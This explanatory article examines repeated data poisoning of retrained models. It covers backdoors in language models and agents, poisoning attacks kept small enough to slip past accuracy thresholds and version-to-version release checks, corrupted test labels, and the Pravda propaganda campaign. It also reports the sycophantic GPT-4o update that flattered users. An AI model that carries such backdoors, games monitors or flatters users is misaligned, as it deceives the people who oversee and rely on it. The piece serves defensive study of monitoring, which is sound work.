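# Why accuracy thresholds miss repeated data poisoning in models that are retrained

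## What is repeated poisoning of a retraining pipeline, and has it happened?

A machine-learning model learns from examples, such as messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, or medical samples that a laboratory has tested. These examples become outdated as spammers change their wording or hospitals replace their instruments, because the relation between an input and its correct answer shifts. Engineers call this change drift. The usual remedy is retraining, which means collecting newer examples, training a new version of the model, checking it, and replacing the old version. Many organisations automate this cycle with a system called a retraining pipeline, and each pass through the cycle is one training round.

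Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, and a poisoned record is one training example that an attacker has added or altered. A retraining pipeline gives the attacker another opportunity with every round. In repeated poisoning, the attacker spreads the corruption over several rounds and keeps the amount in each one small. The name is not standard, and authors also call it reiterative or chronic poisoning, or a "boiling frog" attack, after the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly.

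The check meant to stop a poisoned round of retraining from reaching the public is often a simple rule, such as an accuracy threshold. An accuracy threshold raises an alarm when measured accuracy falls below a set level or drops by more than a set amount.

### One training round, step by step

Suppose the pipeline maintains a spam filter.

1. The pipeline collects new records. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on automated machine-learning pipelines, lists web scraping, sensors, programming interfaces and crowdsourcing among the usual sources. Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can write data at this step.
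2. Each record needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Users of a mail service supply it by pressing a button, so an outsider with an account can write labels as well as messages. Other operators download their labels: Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, give the example of VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files, as a source of labelled malware.
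3. The records go into a training store. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, described the arrangement in its basic form: new data wait in a buffer, and the system trains a new classifier from the buffer after a fixed interval, or sooner if performance falls below a limit. The attacker in their study adds records to that buffer. Few outsiders can reach a store directly, but whatever they slipped in during the first two steps stays there for as long as the operator keeps it.
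4. The pipeline trains the new version, either from scratch or by training an existing model further (fine-tuning). An operator who hires an outside firm for this step lets that firm tamper with the training itself. Otherwise the outsider acts only through the records.
5. The candidate faces a release check, the test that it must pass before it replaces the current version. In the simplest case the operator measures accuracy on data that the model did not see in training and releases the model if the score is satisfactory. Larger organisations add manual review. As Cinà and colleagues describe the procedure, the operator obtains the test data by splitting the collected data in two, so an outsider who can write training records can often write some of the test records too.
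6. The new version goes into service. Outsiders can send it inputs and watch what it does with them. Its decisions also affect which messages users see and label next, one of several routes by which a bad round reaches the following one.
7. The operator monitors the live system through summary numbers. User reports feed some of those numbers, which gives outsiders another way in, and a bad number may start the next round early.

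The attacker can poison the data without breaking into any system, because collection and labelling are open to users by design. A spam filter that ignored its users would stop working within months. Passwords and access controls protect the stored data and the training machines, but they do little to stop a hundred thousand accounts from submitting false labels through a button they are allowed to use.

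### What the attacker wants from the model

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, writes the poisoned training set as $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p$, where $\mathcal{D}$ contains the clean samples and $\mathcal{D}_p$ the poisoned records. The operator believes that the pipeline trains on $\mathcal{D}$ alone. The survey sorts attacks by the errors that $\mathcal{D}_p$ is meant to cause.

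Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's overall performance. In the survey's example, an attacker swaps labels between pictures of dogs and parrots, and the classifier becomes worse at telling any dog from any parrot. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) was an early demonstration on a real filter, and showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of SpamBayes's training messages could make the filter useless.

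Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors only on chosen cases. For example, a model might label one photograph of a dog as a parrot while classifying almost every other picture correctly. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a targeted attack, which kept specific emails from reaching the victim. Cinà and colleagues describe a commercial example in which a firm floods a customer with spam containing a rival's name until the customer's filter discards the rival's genuine offers.

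A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. In the best-known experiment, the trigger was a yellow sticker on a traffic sign. The classifier identified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified those with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers measured accuracy, but targeted poisoning and backdoors leave the model correct on the ordinary inputs used to measure it. Much real abuse falls somewhere between the two. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from inside Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) uses "model skewing" for attempts to shift the boundary between good and bad content in the attacker's favour. A skewed spam filter still works for most mail but lets one sender's spam through. He uses "feedback weaponization" for the reverse, in which false complaints make a system punish legitimate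 content. Any of these attacks can be repeated over several rounds of retraining.

### The checks that operators rely on

A heuristic monitor is a cheap rule of thumb that watches a summary number and carries no guarantee against an adversary. Operators commonly use some mixture of these:

- limits on accuracy, or on recall, which is the share of true cases that the model catches;
- a comparison of the candidate with the version now in service, for instance by running both on the same traffic before release, as Bursztein recommends;
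- a score on a fixed, curated test set that every candidate must handle correctly, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset";
- drift alarms, which compare the statistics of recent inputs or predictions with those of an earlier period.

Accuracy thresholds are appealing because they are easy to use. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total, so it takes very little computation, requires no knowledge of how the model works, and can be calculated as soon as the correct answers arrive. A pipeline can then compare it with a limit and act without a person. These rules are good at catching the problems engineers introduced them for, such as a broken sensor, a corrupted export or a change of season. Those problems don't adapt to the limit, but an attacker may know what it is and try to keep accuracy within it.

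*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol that describes the whole arrangement in unusual detail. The team built a classifier at a hospital in Sichuan, China, that predicts whether a sample of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resists carbapenems, an important class of antibiotics. The classifier uses a mass spectrum, which the laboratory records within minutes to identify the species. The standard resistance test takes 48 to 72 hours after culture, so an early warning would help doctors choose a drug in the meantime. The team trained the model on 1,766 bacterial samples (isolates) from 2024 and 2025 and tested it on 633 from 2026.

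A monitoring program compares the model's predictions with the laboratory results as they come in and recomputes four numbers. With $TP$ and $FN$ for the resistant isolates that the model catches and misses, and $TN$ and $FP$ for the susceptible ones that it clears and wrongly flags, the limits are these:

| Number | Definition | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 0.55 |
| Specificity | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | 0.90 |
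| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/\text{all isolates}$ | 0.85 |
| MCC (Matthews correlation coefficient) | $\dfrac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$ | 0.50 |

The MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions that carry no information. Accuracy alone is not enough here because 558 of the 633 isolates from 2026 were susceptible. A model that labelled every isolate susceptible would be 88% accurate and pass the accuracy limit without finding a single resistant infection. It would fail the recall limit, but that limit still allows many resistant isolates to be missed. In a monitoring run on 551 of the same isolates, the classifier had a recall of 0.636, so it missed about 36 of every 100 resistant isolates, and the alarm sounds only when it misses more than 45.

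The hospital's protocol calls for retraining every six months, and immediately after any alert. Each retraining adds the newly confirmed isolates to the training pool. An alert therefore puts the most recent records into the next version's training data, which is a hazard if those records caused the alert. The release check uses AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen resistant isolate above a randomly chosen susceptible one. A candidate goes into service only if its AUC on a held-out recent period is at least as high as the current model's. Each release replaces the current model, so candidates are compared with a moving baseline that the pipeline itself updates. Li and colleagues say that they reasoned out these rules without validating them empirically, and they wrote them with drift in mind.

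The protocol does have one real protection against poisoning, though, apart from the four limits. Its labels come from laboratory tests, in which a technician exposes the bacteria to the antibiotic meropenem and reads the result against a published standard. To plant a false label, an attacker would have to falsify a test or get into the hospital's records. The monitor uses the same test results, so an outsider cannot make the monitoring results look better either. The spam filter's labels and monitoring data, by contrast, both come partly from the people it is supposed to stop.

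Data can still be corrupted between the laboratory test and the training dataset. When the Sichuan team checked its research dataset of 2,399 isolates against the hospital's primary records, it found 287 susceptible isolates with an incorrect entry for a resistance enzyme. The cause was a data-saving error in an intermediate export, not an attack. The labels were correct, and the team removed the incorrect entries.

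### Recorded cases

Gmail's spam filter comes closest to the definition, because outsiders repeatedly submitted false labels in bulk to a system that learns from labels. Google describes its spam protection as machine learning "powered by user feedback", and Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to exploit this by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether these attempts changed the filter, how many training rounds fell within the period, or whether one group was behind all four. Google's chart shows only the attempts that were big enough to stand out, so an attacker who kept each attempt small would not appear on it.

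Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous but weaker example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within hours it was posting racist messages. Both surveys by Cinà and colleagues cite it as poisoning in practice, as does MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the copy of the ATLAS entry on PromptRiskDB, attackers used a "repeat after me" function to skew Tay's dataset, and the bot then produced such language unprompted. Reports from the time are less definite. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), users obtained some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words, but other replies were "organic", and Microsoft spoke of a coordinated attack on a vulnerability it did not describe. A Microsoft spokesperson, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*,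 blamed users who abused the bot's "commenting skills".

Repeating an insult on request doesn't require a program to learn anything. Tay's organic replies suggest that it did learn something, but without an account of the mechanism, nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of its behaviour came from poisoned data. Tay shows that a system open to public input can go wrong visibly within an afternoon, but its failure was not gradual.

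The ATLAS material on PromptRiskDB also describes a 2020 incident that gets less attention but is more directly relevant to stored training data. Analysts at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a tool to generate many mutated copies of a single file and submitted them to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. Some of the copies could not run but were still labeled as part of that family. Security firms train malware detectors on labels from such platforms, so bad samples there can enter the training data of many models at once. The entry does not report that any detector became worse.

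### The Pravda network, and the difference between training and search

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern chatbots and propaganda. The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for the company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of answers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had already proposed the term "LLM grooming" for seeding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb it. The group was more careful than the headlines that followed, referring to the network's "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt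 AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Such an article can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A chatbot with web search fetches pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. If a Pravda page is among the results, the answer may repeat it, but the model itself has not changed, and the operator can end the problem by blocking the site. The article can also end up in the text on which a company trains its next model. The claim can then persist in the model's weights after the website has gone, and according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), only a full retraining can remove it. Only this second route is data poisoning in the sense used here.

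Almost all the published figures concern chatbot answers, and they vary widely. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, submitted 13 prompts to four chatbots from two countries, with repetitions. It also criticises the NewsGuard audit for using obscure prompts, not disclosing its prompt set, and mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. In July 2026 the think tank Demos published an analysis, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), of claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation. The newest test is the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

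| Audit | What it tested | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 chatbots, Pravda claims | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 4 chatbots, 416 answers, Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | 5 models, 3,000 answers, claims of one foundation | about one in six |
| GDI | 2 models, 128 answers each on contested claims | 70% and 71% |

Most of the spread in results probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately asked about topics that mainstream media hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for a topic in one of these "data voids", the propaganda site may be the only result. The 2025 audit supports this explanation. In it, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all in reply to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories, and only four used the link to support a false claim. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro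 chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, which found more than 800,000 articles on the German Pravda site in three years but only two citations of the network in 30 chatbot queries.

So the evidence for poisoned search results is fairly good, at least for obscure topics, but it is little evidence of poisoned training data. A citation shows what a search engine returned. A model trained on Pravda text could repeat the claims without citing anyone, and these audits can't distinguish this from an ordinary mistake.

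DFRLab investigated whether Pravda articles could be reaching language models through their training data. It searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies text for many of these models and adds roughly two billion items with each monthly release. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This fits the pattern of repeated poisoning, in which an outsider adds material to a shared source of training data month after month, and each new generation of models draws on a later copy that contains more of it.

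There is no proof that a model learned from the Pravda material. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, would continue known articles word for word when given their first sentence. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so the test could not work for Pravda. Among other sources, the model reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, but nothing from a different Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. An article's presence in the archive is thus a poor guide to whether a model learned it, since developers filter and deduplicate data before training. Even a chatbot whose model has memorised an article won't necessarily assert its claims to users. DFRLab's statement that training data have "already been compromised" is true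 of the archive, but it is still a forecast about Pravda's effect on any particular model.

### How common is it?

Nobody seems to have published a count of these attacks. *Towards Secure MLOps* includes a research question about how many threats to machine-learning pipelines have appeared in real incidents, but it covers stolen models and leaked credentials as well as poisoning. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists the whole Pravda campaign as a single entry, Incident 968, with "allegedly" in the title. The press reports attached to that entry include Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025). *Wild Patterns Reloaded* cites a survey in which industry named poisoning as its largest concern, but that doesn't show how often poisoning happens.

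We found no public case from 2025 or 2026 in which investigators traced an attacker's records through several training rounds and measured the harm to the model, but this is weak evidence of safety. Tay was recorded in incident registers because its failure was obvious, and the Gmail campaigns became public because Google detected them and chose to write about them. A victim would not detect, and so could not report, a slow campaign that stayed within its monitoring limits.

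## Why can accuracy stay within its limits while a model is being corrupted?

An accuracy figure is an average over the cases in a test set. Each case counts the same, so a kind of case that is rare in the test set hardly affects the figure, however badly the model handles it. Divide the test cases into groups, and let $w_g$ be the share of cases in group $g$ and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on that group. Overall accuracy is then

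$$A = \sum_g w_g \, a_g$$

If the model gets worse on one group only, $A$ falls by the loss in that group multiplied by $w_g$.

### A worked example

Suppose the operator of a spam filter tests each new version on 10,000 messages and normally finds that it classifies 95% of them correctly. Fifty of the messages, or 0.5%, are fake invoices, and the filter gets 5% of those wrong, the same as for other mail. An attacker then poisons the training data so that the next version gets 65% of the fake invoices wrong and treats all other mail as before. On average, the test results look like this:

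| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 50 fake invoices | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| Errors on the other 9,950 messages | 497.5 | 497.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.7% |

The filter now lets through about two in three fake invoices, but accuracy has dropped by only 0.3 points, so an alarm set to a one-point drop doesn't go off. It wouldn't go off even if the filter missed every fake invoice, because 50 messages can change total accuracy by at most half a point. In general, a model can fail on every example in a group without triggering the alarm if the group's share of the test set is smaller than the drop the operator tolerates.

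A stricter limit runs into chance. If the operator draws fresh test messages each time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.22 points. The drop of 0.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors. An alarm at that level would stop about one clean release in twelve.

A bigger test set reduces the noise. With a million messages, the standard error is about 0.02 points, so a drop of 0.3 stands out. But the fake invoices still have a weight of 0.5%, and the operator still has to decide whether 0.3 points is an attack or an ordinary week of drift. Testing both versions on the same 10,000 messages also helps. Suppose clean retraining changes the verdict on 200 messages, on average half for the better and half for the worse. A net loss of 30 or more would happen by chance in about one round in fifty.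 That would give an operator who counts changed verdicts some reason to look closer, even though the 0.3-point drop in accuracy is within a one-point limit.

Scoring the 50 fake invoices separately reveals the corruption immediately. The operator expects two or three errors, give or take 1.5, and finds more than 30, which is too many to plausibly be chance. But the operator has to know beforehand that fake invoices are the group to score, which is a question for the design of defences. Results from small groups are also noisy, so with 50 cases the operator could easily miss a rise in errors from 5% to 10%.

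Alongside accuracy, the hospital in Sichuan monitors recall, the share of resistant bacteria that the model catches. Recall is also an average, so it can stay above its limit even if the model starts missing one small group of resistant bacteria. The hospital's 2026 test data contained 75 resistant isolates. If five belonged to one strain and the model went from catching all five to missing all five, a recall of 0.64 would fall to about 0.57, still above the alert limit of 0.55.

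### Cases that the test set does not contain

With a backdoor, the inputs that contain the trigger have zero weight in the formula. If no photograph in the test set shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the classifier's behaviour on such signs doesn't affect its measured accuracy, even if the test set has ten times as many ordinary photographs. The attacker decides how often the trigger appears once the model is in service, so a case with no weight in testing may be common later.

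*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) showed that targeted poisoning can corrupt a small image classifier without visibly changing its accuracy. The attacker could slightly alter some of the training pictures, whose labels stayed correct, and wanted the finished model to classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. The team trained 72 models on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the training pictures poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned. In all three sets, accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training, levelled off at about 80%, and the accuracy curves were indistinguishable.

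The clean models classified the chosen bird correctly, nearly all the models with 5% poison classified it as a dog, and those with 0.5% were split between the two. An operator could not have made this comparison without knowing which photograph the attacker had picked. The test set held 10,000 pictures, so misclassifying one bird lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

The curves come from one bird and one type of network. In broader tests with 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Overall accuracy fell noticeably only when Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the set.

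A more suitable metric doesn't help if the test data doesn't contain the trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on four types of model that use intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The trigger was a specific pattern of missing measurements. Gaps are normal in these records, where on average 57% of the entries are empty. The researchers assumed that the attacker could alter part of the dataset before the victim trained on it.

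Only 11.5% of the test patients died, so accuracy alone would be of little use, as with the Sichuan isolates. The team therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model finds the rare cases without too many false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.115. With 2% of the training records poisoned, the score fell by an average of about 0.01 on ordinary test records, but by as much as 0.45 on records containing the trigger, which put the models below random guessing.

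An ordinary test can detect an attack that poisons too much of a scarce class. In one version of the attack, the attacker wanted dying patients classified as survivors, and poisoning 5% of the training data visibly reduced performance on clean records. Only 13.5% of the training records belonged to patients who died, so the attack used up more than a third of them and left the models too few to learn from.

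### How many poisoned records are enough?

Operators who can't see a backdoor in their accuracy figures may still hope that clean data will dilute it. This hope assumes that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which gets harder as the dataset grows. Earlier research on language models encouraged the idea by assuming that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%.

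*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

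The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

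The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment, it used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on question-and-answer pairs, with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The attack passed 80% success at about the same number of poisoned examples for each size of dataset:

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples needed | Share of the dataset |
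|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% |
| 10,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their fine-tuning results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

A limit set as a percentage of bad data therefore becomes weaker as the store grows. A rule that tolerates 0.1% allows one poisoned record in a store of 1,000 but 100 in a store of 100,000, which is more than the German backdoor needed.

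Spot checks weaken in the same way. Suppose that documents average 1,000 tokens and a reviewer reads 10,000 of them at random, recognising every poisoned one they read. For the smallest model in the study, trained on the usual amount of text, the reviewer has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, compared with about 1% for the largest.

Standard benchmarks also failed to reveal the poison. The team gave the language-switching backdoor to Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its scores on eight common tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one percentage point. The largest change was on a logic test called LogiQA, where the clean model scored 23.0% and the backdoored model scored 22.0%. The clean model's published score was 21.5%, so two measurements of the same model differed by 1.5 points, more than the backdoor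 changed the score.

In another experiment, the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on tests of general ability. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, twice on 1,000 examples, once with 100 of them poisoned and once with none. Fine-tuning damaged general ability in both cases, but the poisoned model scored 75% on the easier of two sets of science questions, compared with 50% for the clean one, and also led on the other two tests. The team suspects this was because the poisoned model's training data were more varied. These were single models answering 100 questions per test, so the exact gap means little. Still, a release check that chose between the two by benchmark score would have picked the one with the backdoor.

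#### How far the result reaches

The backdoors in the study were simple: gibberish, a change of language, and compliance with harmful requests. More complicated behaviour may take more examples, as *SilentCall* (2026) suggests. It tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent use a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000. So 250 examples are not always enough, but the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The training loss, which engineers watch to see whether training is going well, did not reveal the backdoor.

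The share of poisoned examples still mattered somewhat in those runs, because the clean examples taught the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few clean examples, a tester could find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The attacker in *SilentCall* therefore needed enough poisoned examples to install the behaviour, but no more than the number of clean ones.

A second limit is that Souly and colleagues did not assess whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a small simulation, they trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia the training brought it close to zero. These results are encouraging, but the team chose the training to match a backdoor they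 knew involved German, and a defender usually wouldn't know that.

Earlier results are mixed on whether poisoning survives later training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises them as showing that poison from the first stage of training can persist even at rates of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Souly and colleagues read the same literature more cautiously, noting that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish seemed to persist, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies survival in AI agents, measuring backdoors after each of three later training stages in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

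### False, late and missing answers

We have assumed so far that the test labels are correct, but poison can also get into the test set, which often comes from the same collected data as the training data.

If the attacker's accounts have labelled all 50 fake invoices "not spam", the test counts correct decisions about them as errors. The old filter is marked wrong for the 95% it blocks, while the poisoned filter is marked right for the 65% it lets through. Measured accuracy is now about 94.55% for the old filter and 94.85% for the poisoned one, so the 0.3-point loss has become a 0.3-point gain. A rule that releases a candidate only if it does at least as well as the current version would release the poisoned filter, and scoring the invoices separately would make that filter look even better.

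Partial contamination has a weaker effect of the same kind. If a share $c$ of the group's test labels is false, and the model's real error rate in the group rises by $\Delta e$, measured accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A_{\text{measured}} = -(1-2c)\, w\, \Delta e$$

The effect of false test labels is easiest to calculate when there are two possible labels and the false ones are spread evenly over the group the attacker has chosen. If a quarter of the group's labels are false, the test shows half the damage. If half are false, it shows none, and if more than half are false, the damage appears as an improvement. The attacker needs to corrupt labels only in that group, which may be a tiny part of the whole test set.

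Correct labels can also come too late. The Sichuan hospital learns within days whether a bacterium was resistant, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Suppose a pipeline releases a new version every six months and the correct labels take a year to arrive. By the time the first results for a version come in, the pipeline has already released two more, and both may have been trained on the same poisoned records.

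Accuracy figures leave out predictions whose correct answers are never learned. When a lender's model rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Users rarely correct a spam filter when it deletes a message they haven't seen. A patient whose scan is classified as healthy usually doesn't have a biopsy that could reveal a mistake. An attacker who wants errors of this kind can cause them with little risk that they will be counted in the accuracy figure.

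*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiology case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, or 0.025%. The resulting model misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble existing disparities in health care, so nobody suspects the model until a review of patient outcomes years later.

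This scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it in an experiment. Abtahi and colleagues say their estimate that such attacks commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months is also expert judgement. The evidence for the number of images comes from laboratory studies, many of which used general image collections rather than medical scans. The delay in the scenario doesn't need experimental support, because a hospital can't count a missed cancer as an error until someone finds the cancer.

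### A failure without an attacker

Release checks can miss a serious change in behaviour even when nobody is trying to evade them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the release checks did not stop the update.

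OpenAI's usual offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

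In the terms used above, sycophancy had a weight of zero in the release checks. The update also included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's A/B test then judged the result partly by whether users approved of it. If training on approval was making the model worse, a test based on approval was likely to reward the change. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

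The company completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. It could react this fast because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer people would have seen a backdoor, because it would have appeared only to those who typed the trigger.

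### What accuracy thresholds do catch

By contrast, an accuracy threshold can catch indiscriminate poisoning, because the attacker is trying to lower the accuracy that the threshold measures. If poisoning lowers the spam filter's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the filter makes about 500 more mistakes on the test, and the drop in accuracy is 23 standard errors. No operator with a working threshold and uncorrupted test labels would release that version. Such a check would have caught the 2008 attack on SpamBayes immediately.

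Huang and colleagues likewise consider attacks on overall performance easier to defend against than targeted ones. Their own method was less successful when they aimed it at the whole test set instead of a single picture, raising the error rate by only a few percentage points.

An accuracy threshold limits how much general harm an attacker can do in one training round, if the operator has enough correctly labelled test cases and gets the labels in time. An attacker who wants to ruin the whole model therefore has to keep each round's drop in accuracy below the limit and repeat the attack. This can work if the operator compares each new version only with the one before it.

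## Why do small steps get past a check that compares each version with the last?

Suppose an attacker lowers the spam filter's accuracy by 0.3 points in every training round, starting from 95%. The release check compares each candidate with the version in service and rejects it if accuracy has fallen by more than one point. It compares 94.7% with 95.0% in round 1, and 94.4% with 94.7% in round 2. The drop is 0.3 points every time, so every candidate passes. After ten rounds accuracy is 92%, and the filter misclassifies 800 of every 10,000 messages instead of 500. The check would have rejected a candidate that lost all three points in one round.

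Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so a loss of accuracy that passes the check once never counts again.

If the operator tests on 10,000 fresh messages each round, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that measurement noise sets off the alarm at some point in the ten rounds. But the operator would probably repeat the test, get a difference of about 0.3 points, and release the version.

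The Sichuan hospital's rule allows no drop in accuracy: a candidate must do at least as well as the current model. Whether a candidate passes therefore depends heavily on luck. Suppose a spam filter is truly worse by 10 messages in 10,000, and retraining changes the verdict on 200 messages, as in the earlier example. That filter would still match or beat its predecessor on the test about one time in four. The rule would also reject nearly half of all clean candidates that are exactly as good as the current version, which few operators would tolerate for long.

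### Fixed references and running totals

A fixed reference is a trusted score, dataset or model that the operator keeps unchanged across rounds. If the operator of the spam filter compares every candidate with the original 95%, the one-point limit raises an alarm in round 4, when accuracy falls to 93.8%.

Even this check ignores the first three rounds, although all three point the same way. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, makes use of them. Quality engineers have used it since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. It keeps a running total $S$ of how far accuracy falls short of the reference:

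$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + \text{reference} - \text{accuracy}(t) - k\bigr)$$

The total $S$ starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ every round keeps small, harmless shortfalls from adding up. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a run of good results from pushing the total below zero, which would hide a later decline.

With $k = 0.2$ and $h = 1$, both in percentage points, the first round adds $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$, the second adds $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and the third adds $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The total is then 1.2, which is above $h$, so the alarm sounds in round 3. The table also shows what happens if the pipeline updates the reference to the previous version's accuracy every round.

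| Round | Accuracy | Fall from 95% | $S$, reference fixed at 95% | $S$, reference updated every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 94.4% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.9 | 1.2 (alarm) | 0.3 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 1.2 (alarm) | | 0.4 |
| 10 | 92.0% | 3.0 | | 1.0 |
| 11 | 91.7% | 3.3 | | 1.1 (alarm) |

With an updated reference, each round adds only 0.1 to the total, and the alarm comes in round 11. A slightly slower attack would never trigger it, because a loss of 0.2 points a round or less does not exceed the allowance. The next table gives the round of the first alarm for several speeds of attack, ignoring measurement noise.

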